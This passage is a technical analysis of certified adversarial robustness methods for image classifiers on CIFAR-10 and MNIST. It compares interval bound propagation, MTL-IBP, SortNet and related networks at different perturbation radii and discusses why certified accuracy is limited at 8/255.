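| Radius | IBP, certified | MTL-IBP, certified | EDAC, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 55.99% | 64.41% | 72.42% |
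| 8/255 | 35.28% | 35.41% | 42.48% |

The gap between IBP and EDAC is 16 points at 2/255 and seven at 8/255. MTL-IBP closes about half of the gap at the smaller radius but only about 2% at the larger one. EDAC's figure overstates its true robustness by an unknown amount, but the smaller gap can hardly be the only reason the advantage shrinks.

The methods fail on partly different images. Mao and colleagues compared six networks trained with certified methods at 8/255. The verifier certified 2,268 of the 10,000 test images for all six networks and 5,206 for none, so it certified almost 48% for at least one. The networks differ much more in which images are certified than in how many. Combining the networks would not be enough to reach 48%, because when two of them give different certified answers, a user can't tell which one to trust without the true label.

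### Larger boxes are harder to verify

The two-input network shows how the radius affects a proof. If we shrink its box from radius 1 to 0.25, the same factor of four that separates 8/255 from 2/255, the true maximum of Δ is −0.875 and the IBP bound is −0.5, so interval arithmetic proves robustness by itself. At radius 1, the error in the IBP bound grows from 0.375 to 1.5 and the margin shrinks from 0.875 to 0.5. The error now exceeds the margin, so a verifier has to split a neuron. In a real network, a larger box also makes more ReLUs unstable, which adds to the number of possible splits.

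The verifier settles almost all images at 8/255. For the MTL-IBP network in CTBENCH, the difference between adversarial and certified accuracy is 61 images at 8/255, compared with 328 at 2/255, so even a perfect verifier could add only 0.6 points to certified accuracy at the larger radius.

The verifier leaves so few images undecided because training at this radius, with about half the weight on the IBP loss, has already made the network easy to verify. Few images were left for branch and bound to resolve, so its small contribution at 8/255 (0.8 points in De Palma and colleagues' results) is weak evidence about how well it handles large boxes.

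Experiments that change the strength of the IBP term and retrain the network are better evidence. At 8/255, certified accuracy fell when De Palma and colleagues reduced MTL-IBP's α and when Müller and colleagues made SABR's box too small, even with branch-and-bound verification. SABR's adversarial accuracy rose as its certified accuracy fell, which suggests that the networks became more robust but harder to verify. Attacking more of the network in TAPS didn't help certification at this radius either. CTBENCH tested only α values of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 at 8/255, so it adds little evidence here.

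The search by Kaulen and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Their version of CROWN-IBP has a setting for how much of the tighter CROWN bound remains in the loss at the end of training. A larger share worked better at 2/255, but at 8/255 the best networks needed a share close to zero, so training finished on plain interval bounds. For IBP, training with a radius larger than 8/255 increased certified accuracy. The optimizer changed many settings at once, so these results isolate the cause less cleanly than the tests that varied only α.

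### Tight bounds and inactive neurons

In CTBENCH, networks with lower propagation tightness, a sign of weaker regularization, had higher certified accuracy at the smaller radii. This relationship did not hold at the larger radii, where the networks were much tighter overall. Mao and colleagues conclude that reducing regularization is crucial, but that doing it badly can lower certified accuracy, especially at large radii.

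These measurements are correlations between trained networks, and the methods differ in many ways besides tightness. The lack of correlation at 8/255 is also hard to interpret because, apart from CROWN-IBP, which reached 32.59%, the methods have nearly the same certified accuracy, and most of the differences are no larger than the variation between runs.

CTBENCH also measures the share of neurons that are active on an unmodified image. On MNIST, TAPS and MTL-IBP keep more neurons active at a radius of 0.3 than at 0.1, while IBP does not. On CIFAR-10, none of the certified methods keeps more neurons active at the larger radius, although adversarial training does. Mao and colleagues take this as a sign that current methods still use too little of the network at large radii. They suggest improving the early phase of training, when the radius is still growing, because neurons that stop activating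 altogether are hard to reactivate.

The MNIST results give reasons to doubt this explanation. At perturbation size 0.1, the more accurate networks have fewer active neurons. At 0.3, TAPS and MTL-IBP keep more neurons active than IBP, but their certified accuracy is only 0.1 to 0.15 points higher. Even ordinary training leaves only 36% of neurons active on CIFAR-10, so a low share isn't harmful in itself. Resistance to large perturbations might also require a network to ignore more of the image, in which case inactive neurons would result from robustness rather than hinder it.

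The training recipe of Shi and colleagues is the closest thing to a direct test. It keeps more neurons active and raised certified accuracy at 8/255, but it also stops the bounds from exploding early in training, so the gain may not come from the additional active neurons.

Mao and colleagues directly tested another form of regularization by adding a small penalty on the absolute size of the weights to IBP training. The same penalty raised certified accuracy from 55.45% to 55.99% at 2/255 but lowered it from 35.28% to 34.36% at 8/255. The gain at 2/255 is within the variation between runs, while the loss at 8/255 is about three times the standard deviation. After tuning, none of the certified methods in CTBENCH used this penalty at 8/255. These results fit the view that interval training for a large radius already restricts the weights so much that restricting them further does harm.

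Teacher-based training has the same difficulty. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* reports that the AD-CERT student's standard accuracy is 9.5 points below its teacher's at 2/255 and almost 20 points below at 8/255, where the teacher has 73.55% standard and 41.99% adversarial accuracy.

### SortNet limits sensitivity by construction

*Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) builds the restriction into the network instead of the loss. Its network, SortNet, is 1-Lipschitz with respect to the ℓ∞ norm, so if no input value changes by more than ε, no output changes by more than ε. The true class's score can fall by at most ε and a rival's can rise by at most ε, so a correct answer is guaranteed to be robust if its lead exceeds 2ε. At ε = 8/255, the lead must exceed about 0.063.

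Certification therefore requires only running the network once per image and checking the lead. This took eight seconds for the whole CIFAR-10 test set, compared with about 16 hours for the MTL-IBP network in CTBENCH, although CTBENCH used an older GPU.

An ordinary linear layer is 1-Lipschitz if the absolute values of each neuron's incoming weights add up to at most 1. This keeps the box from growing but severely limits what the network can compute. For example, a neuron with d inputs, each 0 or 1, might need to detect whether any of them is 1. With equal weights of 1/d, a single 1 raises its output by only 1/d, whereas taking the maximum of the inputs would raise it by 1. Zhang and colleagues prove that adding layers doesn't remove this limit. For rules of this kind, there are datasets on which no such network can have a certified radius above 1/(2d), although a 1-Lipschitz function with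 a radius of 1/2 exists.

SortNet avoids the problem by sorting. Each neuron shifts its inputs, takes their absolute values and sorts them from largest to smallest. It then adds them with weights (1 − ρ), (1 − ρ)ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ² and so on, for some ρ between 0 and 1. Sorting never increases the largest change among the values, and the weights add up to at most 1, so the neuron is 1-Lipschitz. With ρ = 0 only the largest value counts, which gives an older design called the ℓ∞-distance net. Training can skip the sorting by dropping each value with probability ρ and taking the maximum of the rest, which equals the weighted sum on average.

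The table compares these designs with the MTL-IBP networks that had the highest certified accuracy in the search by Kaulen and colleagues. Each entry gives standard accuracy, then certified accuracy, on CIFAR-10.

| Network | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞-distance net, original training | 60.33% / 50.94% | 56.80% / 33.30% |
| ℓ∞-distance net, later training | 60.61% / 54.12% | 54.30% / 40.06% |
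| SortNet | 65.96% / 56.67% | 54.84% / 40.39% |
| SortNet with ordinary layers on top | 67.72% / 56.94% | 54.13% / 39.99% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.10% / 64.61% | 51.87% / 35.74% |

At 8/255, SortNet's certified accuracy is over four percentage points higher than that of any of the ReLU networks, and its standard accuracy is as good as most of theirs. The task itself therefore does not limit certified accuracy to about 35%.

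A large enough ReLU network can reproduce SortNet exactly, so the obstacle seems to lie in what interval-based training can find and prove with ordinary layers, not in what ReLU networks can compute. For example, a ReLU network can compute the maximum of a and b as a + ReLU(b − a). But if a and b both lie between 0 and 1, IBP puts b − a between −1 and 1, the ReLU's output between 0 and 1, and the sum between 0 and 2, which is twice as wide as the true range. A network with a built-in maximum would have an exact bound.

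The architecture is only part of the explanation, though. With its original training, the ℓ∞-distance net certified only 33.30% of images at 8/255, fewer than IBP. A new training strategy raised this to 40.06% without changing the design, and SortNet then added just 0.3 points. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) describes the new loss, which adds a penalty to cross-entropy on scaled-up logits. Without scaling, a lead of 0.063 over a single rival class gives a cross-entropy of 0.662, barely below the 0.693 of a tie. The penalty applies only to correctly classified images whose lead is too small. A similar change to the IBP-R penalty for ReLU networks had not raised certified accuracy at 8/255.

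Limiting sensitivity in a different norm does not give the same benefit. BRONet-L, a network from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), limits sensitivity in the ℓ2 norm, which measures the straight-line length of a change. Its standard accuracy is 81.6%, but its adversarial accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 is 21.0%, so no verifier could certify more than that. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. The version Mao and colleagues used for comparison certified at most 14.57% at this radius, and its guarantees hold only with high probability. In the June 2026 comparison in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, SortNet still had the highest certified accuracy at 8/255, but it was the only network there without ReLUs.

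At 2/255, SortNet trails the mixed losses by almost eight points in certified accuracy and more than 11 in standard accuracy. Its limit on sensitivity applies to every possible input, while a ReLU network only has to be robust around the images, and at this radius branch and bound can often prove that it is. SortNet may also do worse because its layers are fully connected, whereas CNN7 uses convolutions, which suit images better. Zhang and colleagues leave a convolutional version as an open problem.
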